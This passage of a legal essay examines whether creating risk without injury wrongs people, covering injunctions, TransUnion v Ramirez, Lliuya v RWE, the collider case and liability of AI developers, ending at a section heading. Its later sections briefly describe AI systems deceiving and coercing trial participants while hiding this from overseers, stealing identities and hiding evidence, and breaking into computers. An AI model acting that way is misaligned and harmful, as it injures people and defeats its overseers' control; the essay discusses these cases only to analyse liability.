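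Her argument about compensation is stronger. Paying everyone on all 1,000 streets directly would cost $500 million. The 99,900 people who stayed well would get $499.5 million of it, and the families of the 100 who died would share the other $500,000. A company that made these payments might have nothing left for later victims, whose need is much greater. Courts have the same worry about paying for medical tests, but it is more serious with direct payments, because a test can at least save someone's life.

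The hybrid rule meets this objection. Every plant still pays $500,000, so each has the same reason to maintain its valves, but all of the money goes to the families of the dead. The healthy neighbours get no cash, which may seem a poor result for a theory that began with their right. McCarthy could answer that they received their guarantee, and that it is worth more when a fund backs it than when it depends on one plant staying in business.

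## Court orders to stop a danger before it causes harm

If the neighbours had learned about the faulty valve before it leaked, they would mainly have wanted the plant to repair it, not pay damages. Courts can sometimes order this through a quia timet injunction (Latin for "because he fears"), a court order that prevents a threatened wrong.

### What the plaintiff has to show

Nobody has an automatic right to such an order, and English judges decide case by case. *Comparative notes on injunction and wrongful risk-taking* (van Boom, 2010) lists factors they have considered. In 1834 a judge weighed how serious the harm would be against how likely it was. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker feared that a heap of chemical waste would one day pollute the river he used, and the judge required proof that the danger was imminent and the damage would be very substantial. Judges also consider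 whether the harm would be irreversible and whether the defendant has ignored the plaintiff's rights before. According to *Don’t even think about it…* (Dobson, 2025), the modern test is whether an order would be fair and just in all the circumstances.

The seriousness of a harm can make up for its low probability, and vice versa, so a small chance of death may count for as much as a large chance of a broken fence. Imminence matters because, if the harm is years away, the plaintiff can return to court later, and the defendant may have dealt with the problem by then. That is a poor reason to wait if the harm will come without warning, as it would if a valve failed.

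Courts also consider the cost of prevention. In *Redland Bricks v Morris* (1970), a brick company's digging had made a neighbour's land slip, and more of it was likely to slip. Preventing this would have cost about £35,000, while the land at risk was worth at most £1,600, so the House of Lords refused to order the work. The plant is in almost the reverse position, since $20,000 of maintenance would remove an expected loss of $500,000.

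English courts remain cautious about granting these orders. Litigation Letter's *Quia timet injunction* describes a homeowner who feared that the council's trees next door would undermine her foundations and, after years of letters, sued the council. A county court thought an injunction justified, but in 2012 the Court of Appeal disagreed. The law firm Pillsbury takes the decision as a sign that English judges are reluctant to act before damage has occurred, at least in nuisance cases, which concern interference with the use of land.

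### Why negligence has almost no injunctions

Injunctions are most familiar in disputes about land. If a stranger plans to cross your field tomorrow, he will commit a trespass as soon as he steps onto it, so the judge only has to predict that he will enter. In a negligence case, the judge would also have to predict an injury.

Adar and Perry could not find any American law review article about injunctions in negligence claims. They say that courts do not grant them, even to reduce serious risks to life. A landowner, by contrast, can get an injunction against someone who repeatedly walks on his grass. On Adar and Perry's account, Michael Buckley could not have obtained an order to end his exposure to asbestos at any time in the three years it lasted, although the railroad admitted that it was careless.

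Adar and Perry blame the harm requirement, which seems only partly right. Courts grant quia timet injunctions before the tort is complete, so the absence of an injury cannot be a conclusive objection. Adar and Perry accept that the doctrine could in theory apply to negligence, but say that it requires a high probability of harm, which plaintiffs can rarely show. Carelessness usually makes an injury possible without making it likely. Each of the plant's neighbours faces only a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying. If all 100 sue together, the court can consider their combined risk, and the chance that at least one of them will die is nearly 10%. Across all 1,000 streets, a death is almost certain. Whether the harm looks probable therefore depends partly on how many of the people at risk sue together.

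Robert Stevens explains the lack of injunctions "for negligence" differently. He argues that an injunction orders someone to comply with a primary duty, whereas "negligence" refers to what a person owes after neglecting that duty. But in *Johnston v NEI* (Stevens 2007), a message to the lawyers' discussion group, he also asks whether employees must wait to be injured before they can get a court to stop a dangerous working practice. He plainly thinks they should not have to. If he is right, the lack of such injunctions is a matter of terminology, and the employees can still ask a court to enforce the primary duty.

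An old story van Boom retells illustrates the case for allowing such orders. Lucius Veratius, a rich Roman, amused himself by hitting strangers in the street, while a slave followed with a purse and paid each of them the 25 coins the law prescribed. If his only legal duty was to pay, Veratius fully complied with the law. A company that carelessly endangers its workers and compensates those who fall ill is in much the same position if no court will order it to stop.

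John Murphy, an English legal scholar, proposed in 2007 that courts should grant injunctions in negligence against an "unjustifiable risk" to life or health, including orders to take precautions. 須加 summarises the proposal in *不法行為に基づく差止に関する序説*, a Japanese introduction to injunctions in tort law. Adar and Perry would go further and presume in favour of an injunction when someone's physical safety is at stake and a simple, effective precaution is available. In other cases, judges would weigh the interests on both sides, as they do now in disputes about land. The valve is an easy case for their presumption, but a driver who is often inattentive would be a hard one because a judge can hardly make sure he pays attention.

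French courts have granted some orders of this kind. An appeal court in Grenoble made the operator of a badly designed golf course rebuild a hole, including its fairway and bunker, because the course endangered the people next door. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), the English Court of Appeal refused to stop a cricket club whose balls kept landing on its neighbours' property. The neighbours relied on negligence as well as nuisance, but the judges gave priority to the public's interest in outdoor recreation.

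Van Boom tests the law with two invented cases. In one, an employee is exposed to a substance that seriously harms 1% of the people who work with it. In the other, each child at a school has a 1% chance of inhaling an asbestos fibre that will kill them about 30 years later. He suggests that French, German and English courts would all order the danger removed, but he is not certain, and Murphy was also unsure about the employee's case. If a court refused to stop the exposure but would later compensate anyone who fell ill, van Boom thinks it would be treating the exposure as acceptable so long as the employer pays for the results. Gardner rejected this view, which treats tort law as a price list.

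### Preventing an injury without a right against risk

A court can justify an injunction against the plant without settling whether people have a right not to be endangered. Suppose each neighbour has only a right that the plant not injure her through carelessness. If the managers don't repair the valve, they may end up violating that right, and a court can protect a right before anyone violates it. Once the danger has passed without injuring anyone, the court has nothing left to prevent and, on this view, nothing to redress. So someone can consistently support an order in March to repair the valve and oppose awarding the neighbours any damages in December.

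The choice between the two rights still affects what the neighbours have to prove. If they have a right against unreasonable risks, the plant will certainly violate it by running with a bad valve, and they need only show that the risk is unreasonable. If they have only a right not to be injured, each of them is asking the court to prevent a violation that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. On Hurd and Moore's view, an order covering all 1,000 plants would restrain about 905 that would never have breached a duty. The judge has no better evidence than the managers have, and a mistaken order costs a plant only $20,000, so the order is less unfair to those plants than it sounds.

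Weinrib can accept such an order, even though he writes, in a casebook that Adar and Perry quote, that "without the materialization of risk into injury, no liability can arise". An order to repair a valve is not liability for anything that has happened. It would also pass his test that the same reason must apply to both parties, because the neighbour's right in her body is why she can ask for the order and why the plant must obey it. But he could not insist that every claim needs someone who has already suffered, because that would rule out an injunction against a man who has announced that he will burn down your house tomorrow.

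Injunctions fit Ripstein's theory better, because he thinks a court awarding damages enforces a right the victim had all along, including before the injury. But he also denies that people have a right to have their bodies and property kept secure, so he must distinguish threatened damage, which a court may stop, from mere insecurity, which it may not. It is hard to see how he could do this without deciding how probable the damage must be.

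An injunction is harder for Goldberg and Zipursky to explain, because a person who is about to be injured has no completed wrong to respond to. They accept early orders for medical monitoring, but they would need to justify an injunction by something other than recourse, perhaps the plant's duty itself. Coleman is in a similar position because he denied that an injunction corrects anything, but that denial gives him no reason to oppose one.

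### TransUnion v Ramirez

The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line between prevention and damages in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked the files of 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, but had not passed on the alerts about the other 6,332.

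A plaintiff in an American federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In TransunUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that 6,332 people had no standing to claim damages for inaccurate alerts in their credit files, which TransUnion had not sent to other businesses during the period at issue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. A person at risk of future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but the risk alone does not support a claim for damages.

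Even if Congress introduced risk-based damages, say by giving $5,000 to each neighbour the plant had put at risk, federal courts would apparently have to turn the neighbours away unless they had suffered something besides the risk. But the ruling is about the powers of federal courts. It doesn't show that the plant did the neighbours no wrong, and state courts, which hear most negligence cases, need not follow it.

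### Lliuya v RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in the city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake called Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake burst through its natural dam and killed several thousand people. Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that global warming was melting the glacier and making another flood likely. He put RWE's share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions since 1965 at about 0.47%, according to the judgment of the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a German appeal court. He wanted the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his house, for example by lowering the lake. The figure was 0.38% by the time of the decision, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

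He relied on a section of the German civil code that lets owners stop a threatened interference with their property. In May 2025 the judges accepted that such a claim was possible in principle. According to the court's summary, *Rechtsprechungsübersicht* (2025), it didn't matter that he lived in Peru or whether RWE had acted unlawfully, because the test is whether the result is unlawful. But the section requires a concrete threat, not just a theoretical danger.

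The claim failed on that requirement. Two court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next 30 years at 1%, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025). Such a flood would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would not damage the structure. Lliuya's own expert thought that thawing rock raised the probability to 10% or even 20%, but the judges refused to apply a general "climate factor" in place of evidence about this site.

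Each of the plant's neighbours faced a smaller risk than that, but the decision does not necessarily rule out an order for them, because this flood was expected to be shallow as well as unlikely. We can infer little from the result about a 1% chance of death, like the one in van Boom's school.

### The case about the end of the world

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other runaway reactions. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the court dismissed the case without judging the physics. The plaintiffs needed to show a major action by the American government, but it had paid less than 10% of the construction cost and had no vote in CERN, the European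 organisation that runs the collider. An appeal failed in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that a speculative fear is not a credible threat of harm, and that an order against the American government would not stop CERN.

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) asks what a judge should have done if the case had gone further. Courts usually refuse an injunction when damages would be an adequate remedy, but nobody could collect damages if the world ended. Some American courts will halt an activity until trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. Johnson points out that the second condition is easy to meet when the defendant risks a delayed experiment and the plaintiff risks the destruction of the planet. The decision then depends on whether the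 questions are serious, and a judge cannot check the physics. The expert witnesses are not neutral either, because they fear for their careers or their lives.

Multiplying the loss by its probability doesn't help much. If the loss of the Earth is infinite, a probability of zero makes the experiment free of risk, while one in a trillion makes the expected loss infinite. Both numbers are reasonable readings of the physicists' assurance that there was no significant risk. Judge Richard Posner avoided infinity by putting a price on human extinction when he assessed an older collider on Long Island. Johnson changed two of his guesses to others that seemed just as reasonable:

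| | Posner | Johnson's variation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of disaster over ten years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Loss if humanity dies out | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net result | −$100 million | +$1.1 billion |

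Posner reaches his figure by valuing each life at only $50,000, on the ground that people will pay very little to avoid tiny risks. Johnson objects that a death is just as bad if it was improbable. At the more usual $5 million per life, the deaths of six billion people would be a loss of $30 quadrillion. A 1-in-1-million chance of that is an expected loss of $30 billion, which would be enough to rule out the project.

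Johnson proposes that judges examine the people who say an experiment is safe. Judges can ask how new the theory is, how long the chain of argument is, whether the organisation tolerates dissent, and who would lose money or standing if the work stopped. Investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster used this approach when they blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that hit the wing. A later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017), adds that scientists can shield an experiment from challenge by how they frame the question of risk.

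This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust an assurance. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a safety argument contains a serious mistake, its conclusion that the risk is one in a trillion deserves little trust. But a judge who finds signs of groupthink still doesn't know how likely the disaster is, and has to decide how much doubt justifies an order. Johnson himself warns that if complexity alone justified an order, anyone could stop any experiment too difficult for a judge to follow.

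## Claims against AI developers before any catastrophe

Suppose an AI company skips $100 million worth of safety tests and releases a system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, for example by helping someone create a deadly virus. The disaster would kill 8 million people, or one in every 1,000 people alive, and nobody can tell in advance who would die. The tests would have removed the danger, but the system has not hurt anyone so far.

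These figures are hypothetical, like those for the chemical plant. Each person's chance of dying is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is the risk that McCarthy's driver imposes on a passer-by. At $5 million for each death, the expected loss is 50 cents per person, or $4 billion for the world's 8 billion people. The company was plainly careless, because $100 million would have prevented an expected loss forty times as large.

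### What present law offers

The European Union's revised product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, apply from 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI systems, as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026) explains that companies that sell AI tools will be liable for the damage their products cause, even if they were not at fault. This can include damage caused by a missing security update while the company still controls the software. The rules require damage, so someone whom a defective system has only endangered gets no compensation under them. According to *Agents IA* (ActuIA 2026), a company that sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) under its own brand will have to pay for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

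The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants a new law to also cover testing and development. Centre-right members answer that the EU already regulates AI through its AI Act. The supporters want liability for harm that AI causes, so their proposals would do little for people who have only been put at risk.

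In the United States, the ordinary harm requirement applies to claims against AI developers. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. A bipartisan group of senators has pushed for civil and criminal liability for cyberattacks and other misuse of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

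Several plaintiffs have nevertheless asked courts to halt or restrict the development of the most advanced AI systems. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for regulation, and the attorney general argued in the motion that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though no court had ordered this. In October eight other states sued the company. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims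 Journal, 2026).

In the broadest suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want the court to forbid any system more capable than the companies' best on that date, and any AI research directed by AI, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). The court had not ruled by the day after the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and Florida's motion was also still pending.

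None of these is a negligence claim by a person who was merely endangered. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the public's health or comfort. They also describe things that have already happened, such as AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. A judge could therefore rule for the nonprofits without deciding whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them.

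### What each theory implies

Coleman and the others were writing about ordinary accidents, so each verdict below is an inference from their theories.

| | Has the company wronged anyone yet? | Does it owe anyone money now? | Could a court order it to withdraw the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman | Left open | No | Yes, but not as corrective justice |
| Weinrib and Ripstein | No | No | Yes, to protect the right not to be injured |
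| Goldberg and Zipursky | No, unless a legislature creates a new wrong | No | Yes, on some ground other than recourse |
| Stephen Perry (outcome responsibility) | Left open | No | Left open |
| McCarthy | Yes, everyone | Yes, or a guarantee of equal value | Probably |
| Adar and Perry | Yes, if the risk is substantial | A token sum, or more for outrageous conduct | Yes |

For Coleman, the company owes nothing because nobody has suffered a loss. This holds even if the disaster would have killed everyone on Earth.

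Stephen Perry's method gives the same answer, because there is no loss to divide yet. After a disaster, it would give the victims an unusually strong claim, because they could not have avoided the risk from the AI system. The motorcyclist in Waldron's story, by contrast, could have taken the bus.

Weinrib and Ripstein would say that the company has violated no right, because it has injured nobody. Awkwardly, this means that no court could ever award damages for a system that killed everyone, because nobody would have a claim until the injury occurred, and nobody would survive it to sue. They can reply that this is a limit on courts, not on rights, and that people's right not to be injured is what entitles them to an injunction in time. That seems right, but the injunction then depends on how probable an injury must be before a court may step in, which Ripstein's account of rights doesn't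 specify.

Goldberg and Zipursky would also find no completed wrong. Their argument for leaving people some room for carelessness is weak here, because skipping $100 million of tests is very different from glancing at a phone. Zipursky also argues that the state owes victims a lawsuit because it forbids them to retaliate. The state likewise forbids people to break into a data centre and switch off a system they think will kill them, and a lawsuit available only after their deaths is a poor substitute for being allowed to stop it. This argument doesn't create a claim under present law, but it gives a legislature a reason to create one.

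McCarthy's theory is the most demanding. Under it, the company infringed the rights of 8 billion people when it released the system. The benefits don't justify this, because the tests would have preserved them and removed the risk. Even a careful developer would owe something for any remaining risk, since McCarthy doesn't treat fault as a condition of liability.

Adar and Perry would say that the company breached its duty of care and threatened people's lives for money. But they limit their moral argument to substantial risks, and a 1-in-10-million chance of death isn't substantial for anyone. The danger looks substantial only when we add up everyone's risk, which gives 800 expected deaths. McCarthy's example of the chemical in the river suggests we should add the risks up, but then the complaint seems to belong less to each person than to all of them together. The problem disappears if the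 risk is bigger. A 1% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 1% chance of death, ten times the risk the plant's neighbours faced.

### A guarantee that nobody could honour

The AI company can't give the guarantee of full payment on which McCarthy's natural lottery rule depends. If the disaster happened, it would owe

8 million × $5 million = $40 trillion.

If the company could raise only $400 billion by selling everything it owned, it would pay one cent on the dollar, and the guarantee would be worth half a cent to each person instead of 50 cents. The threat of liability wouldn't make the company careful either. Its expected bill would be $40 million (a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying $400 billion), which is less than the $100 million cost of the tests.

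This also undermines Honoré's defence of outcome responsibility, which relies on people bearing the losses from their actions as well as keeping the gains. A company in this position keeps all of its gains but would pay only 1% of its losses.

Insurance could not fill the gap. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that policies are currently limited to around $10 billion. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The same filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

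Size is only part of the problem. About 100 people die in separate accidents at the 1,000 chemical plants, so contributions from all the plants can pay for the deaths. A single AI system will almost certainly kill no one, but if it does, 8 million people will die at once. Handfield and Pisciotta's hybrid rule, under which those who impose risks pay for them and the injured receive compensation, fails for the same reason. The company's $4 billion contribution would give each bereaved family $500.

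A government could promise to pay any damages that a developer could not. In 1957 the United States limited the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to buy insurance up to the limit, which left the public to bear any losses beyond it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects this model for AI because it would relieve developers of the risk they most need to worry about. A government payment of $40 trillion would also be hard to call compensation, because it is more than the United States produces in a year and much of it would have to come from the survivors' own taxes, if there were any survivors to pay.

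That leaves payment in advance or prevention. Handfield and Pisciotta's reasoning about the hospital visitor exposed to radiation implies that the company should pay everyone 50 cents now. But they admit that compensating someone for a risk you have already imposed may differ from buying her permission beforehand. The 50 cents also reflects only the danger to each recipient, not what she would pay to keep the same disaster from killing her children.

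An order to run the tests would remove the danger and cost the company $100 million instead of $4 billion. Simons suggests that a defendant might have to show in advance that it could pay for an accident. This requirement would have much the same result, because no company could show that it could pay for a $40 trillion loss, and so none could release the system until it had made it safer.

### Who may sue when everyone is exposed

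Adar and Perry use the duty of care to identify possible plaintiffs. This works when an industrial plant endangers only the people on one street. But the AI company has endangered people around the world, so the duty no longer limits who could sue.

The company may still have wronged individuals as well as the public. If someone poisons a city's reservoir, each person who falls ill has her own claim, however many others fall ill too.

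When everyone is exposed to a risk, the case for leaving the response to individuals is weaker. People can normally choose whether to insist on their private rights, but nobody can accept the risk from an AI system just for herself, because the company can't make the system safe for some people and leave it dangerous for others. One plaintiff who won an injunction would also take the system away from everyone who uses it. Nominal damages of one dollar for each of 8 billion people would total $8 billion, twice the expected loss, so the total would not be nominal in any useful sense.

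Existing rules about who may sue reflect some of these concerns. Traditionally, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if she has suffered a special injury that the rest of the public has not, and a risk of human extinction falls on everyone. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They presumably make this claim to satisfy the California rule. Whether a court will hear their arguments about extinction may therefore depend on how they spent their money. State attorneys general are more natural plaintiffs because they sue on the public's behalf and don't have to show such an injury or loss.

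### Probabilities that experts dispute

To charge the company for the risk, a court would have to estimate the probability of disaster. The company would owe $400 billion if the chance were 1 in 100, but $40 million if it were 1 in a million. Informed people's estimates of the dangers of AI differ by at least that much.

The nonprofits try to avoid a dispute between experts by quoting the companies' own leaders. According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. This evidence is useful because a company can hardly dismiss a danger as fanciful when its chief executive talks about it in public. In the collider case, by contrast, the physicists running the experiment denied any significant risk.

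But Amodei's figure covers everything that every developer might do, while a court would need to know the risk from one company's system. In the interview with Filan, Weil similarly says a jury should ask how risky the developers should have thought this system was when they trained and released it, not how likely AI in general is to cause extinction. He expects each side to bring its own experts. Hetzscholdt adds that the nonprofits tend to assume that a system can't be controlled if it isn't fully understood. Nobody can predict everything about aircraft or medicines either, yet people manage their risks well enough to use them.

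An injunction can require much less precision than damages. The usual standard compares a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent, so $100 million of tests is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 400,000. A judge could order the tests without deciding whether the true chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the only effective precaution were to halt development, and that cost $1 trillion, the chance would have to be above 1 in 40. The nonprofits are asking for something closer to a halt, so they have much more to prove than someone who only wants a company to finish its tests. They could answer that the loss might be far more than 8 million lives, which would lower the threshold, but the court would then have to guess, as in the collider case.

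### Leaving the problem to regulators

These difficulties are a reason to leave catastrophic risks to regulators. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, doesn't need a plaintiff with a special injury, and can hire people who understand the technology. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom Weil is answering, think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Some dangers are also too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that if one developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leaders then take less care in order to stay ahead, nobody could realistically sue the first developer for the results.

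Weil nonetheless objects that regulators have to estimate the same disputed risks, and have to do it earlier, with less evidence. He also thinks nobody yet knows which rules would make very capable systems safe. Regulation works well when companies are neglecting a known precaution, like the skipped tests, and less well when someone still has to invent the precaution. Regulators also may not act. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, according to Claims Journal, which is partly why states and private groups have gone to court.

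Even good regulation wouldn't settle what an AI developer owes the people it endangers. A $4 billion fine would give the developer a reason to run safety tests, whether or not skipping them wronged anyone. Whether people are wronged matters when a legislature decides if companies that follow the rules should be immune from lawsuits. If people have a right not to be carelessly endangered, the government has to justify what immunity takes from them. Otherwise, it only has to decide which policy works best.

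Defenders of the harm requirement could say that people's own governments, not the company, owe them protection. That may be a good answer for Americans, who can vote for stricter rules, but it is a worse one for the person in Lima. She can't vote where the company operates, and that country's government has no obvious duty to protect her. If the company owes her nothing until it injures her, it is hard to see who owes her protection.

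## Damages after a near miss with AI

Gabriel Weil proposes that AI developers pay for the catastrophes they risk, but only once one of their systems has injured someone. The injured person could then recover punitive damages large enough to reflect the disaster that might have happened. Weil calls such an injury a near miss. A pedestrian who jumps clear of a car has also had a near miss, but she is unhurt, and his proposal would not compensate someone in her position.

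### Strict liability and insurance

Weil first proposed this approach in 2024, with strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages as its main parts. A talk announced for February 2026 still included all three (Harvard College, 2026).

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, even if the developer was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers, which are already subject to strict liability. He thinks the negligence test is too narrow. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, and ignores whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects courts to ask only whether an AI developer followed established safety practices. Since nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe, a developer could follow all of those practices and still release something dangerous. But he admits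 in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that judges may find it strange to put software in the same class as dynamite.

Legislatures could act instead. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. Suppose a user tells an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and hides the evidence. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

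Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that negligence is broader than Weil thinks. A court can find that releasing a product at all was negligent, as Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He doubts that juries would sympathise with a developer who argued that nobody could have predicted what its model did. He seems to be right about the law, though a plaintiff would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable.

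Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. If no insurer would cover a system at a price the developer could afford, the developer could release it only by persuading investors to put up the money. This would restrain executives who underestimate the danger and make them pay something for the risk before anyone got hurt. But no policy covers the largest disasters, and Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could therefore harm the people it is meant to protect.

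### Setting the sum

Punitive damages are meant to address losses too big to insure. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each injured participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

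The sums grow quickly if the catastrophe is human extinction. As an illustration, suppose the jury found a one-in-a-million chance that the system would kill all 8 billion people, and valued each death at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $80 billion.

That is 8,000 times the $10 million in compensation.

Weil told Filan that a jury setting the award should consider both the size of the uninsurable risk and whether the precautions that would have prevented the actual injury would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A test that detects when a system is deceiving its overseers would protect the trial participants and everyone else, while a nurse who phoned each volunteer to check that they had really agreed would protect only the participants. If hiring the nurse is the cheapest way to avoid an $80 billion award, the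 company will do that and leave the system as it is. Weil would therefore award more in cases where the same precautions reduce both dangers.

When they do, the award can change a company's incentives. The AI company that skipped $100 million of tests created an expected loss of $4 billion, but it could expect to pay only $40 million, because a catastrophe would bankrupt it. Suppose the untested system also has a 1-in-10 chance of first injuring a few people in a way that reveals the danger, and the tests would prevent this too. A $4 billion award for that danger adds $400 million to what the company can expect to pay, so running the tests saves money. If the chance of such an injury is only 1 in 100, the award adds $40 million, and skipping the tests is still cheaper.

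The proposal keeps the harm requirement, since nobody can sue until the system injures someone. Yet nearly all of the $80 billion is for danger to other people. If the drug had happened to hurt none of the participants, the company would owe nothing, although it had taken the same risk with everyone's lives.

A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply strict liability only after a large disaster, such as one that caused 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A company might be able to pay for a disaster of that size, but the bill would add little deterrence against one that killed 8 million people.

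### What the U.S. Constitution allows

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this condition, and state courts or legislatures could do so. The constitutional guarantee of due process, which also limits punitive damages, is a bigger obstacle.

The Supreme Court's decision in *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993) helps his argument. An oil company had made a bogus claim to other people's oil and gas rights so that it could pay them lower royalties. The owners spent $19,000 on legal fees to defeat the claim, and a jury awarded them that amount plus $10 million in punitive damages. The Court upheld the award, partly because the scheme could have cost the owners millions if it had worked. The lead opinion borrowed an example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could make him pay far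 more than $10 because of the harm he could have caused.

Later decisions were stricter. In *BMW v Gore* (1996), a man had bought a new car without being told that BMW had repainted it. The Supreme Court struck down his punitive award and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused to settle a claim and exposed its customer to ruin. The Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, but allowed exceptions when outrageous conduct causes only a small loss. The widow of an Oregon smoker brought *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), in which the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the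 case.

| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result in the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXO | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| BMW | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Struck down |
| State Farm | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Struck down |
| Philip Morris | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Sent back to Oregon |
| Weil's clinical trial | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 to 1 | |
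| The extinction illustration | $10 million | $80 billion | 8,000 to 1 | |

The ratio alone might not defeat Weil's formula, because courts may count potential harm, and extinction would be an enormous harm. But in the Philip Morris case, the Supreme Court said that this means potential harm to the plaintiff. In the extinction illustration, each participant's expected loss is one-millionth of $10 million, or $10, which comes to $1,000 for all 100 participants. The rest of the $80 billion is for people who are not in court. A court might ignore how unlikely the disaster was and count each participant's death in full, as the story of the gunman suggests. The potential harm to the participants would then be $1 billion, and nine times that is still far less than $80 billion.

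The Philip Morris decision lets a jury consider danger to the public when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. That danger may therefore increase an award, but Weil's formula goes further by using it to calculate the award. The Supreme Court was concerned that defendants cannot raise defences against absent victims, and that juries would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt. The loss of individual defences matters less for extinction, since a developer is unlikely to have a separate defence against each of 8 billion people. Guesswork is a bigger problem, because the jury would be estimating the harm from a disaster that never took place. An $80 billion award would probably fail under these decisions.

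Weil notes that legislation could enact his reform, but a statute cannot override the Constitution. A statute could set a large civil penalty for creating the same risk, which would at least support a punitive award on the last point in the BMW case.

### One plaintiff collecting for everyone

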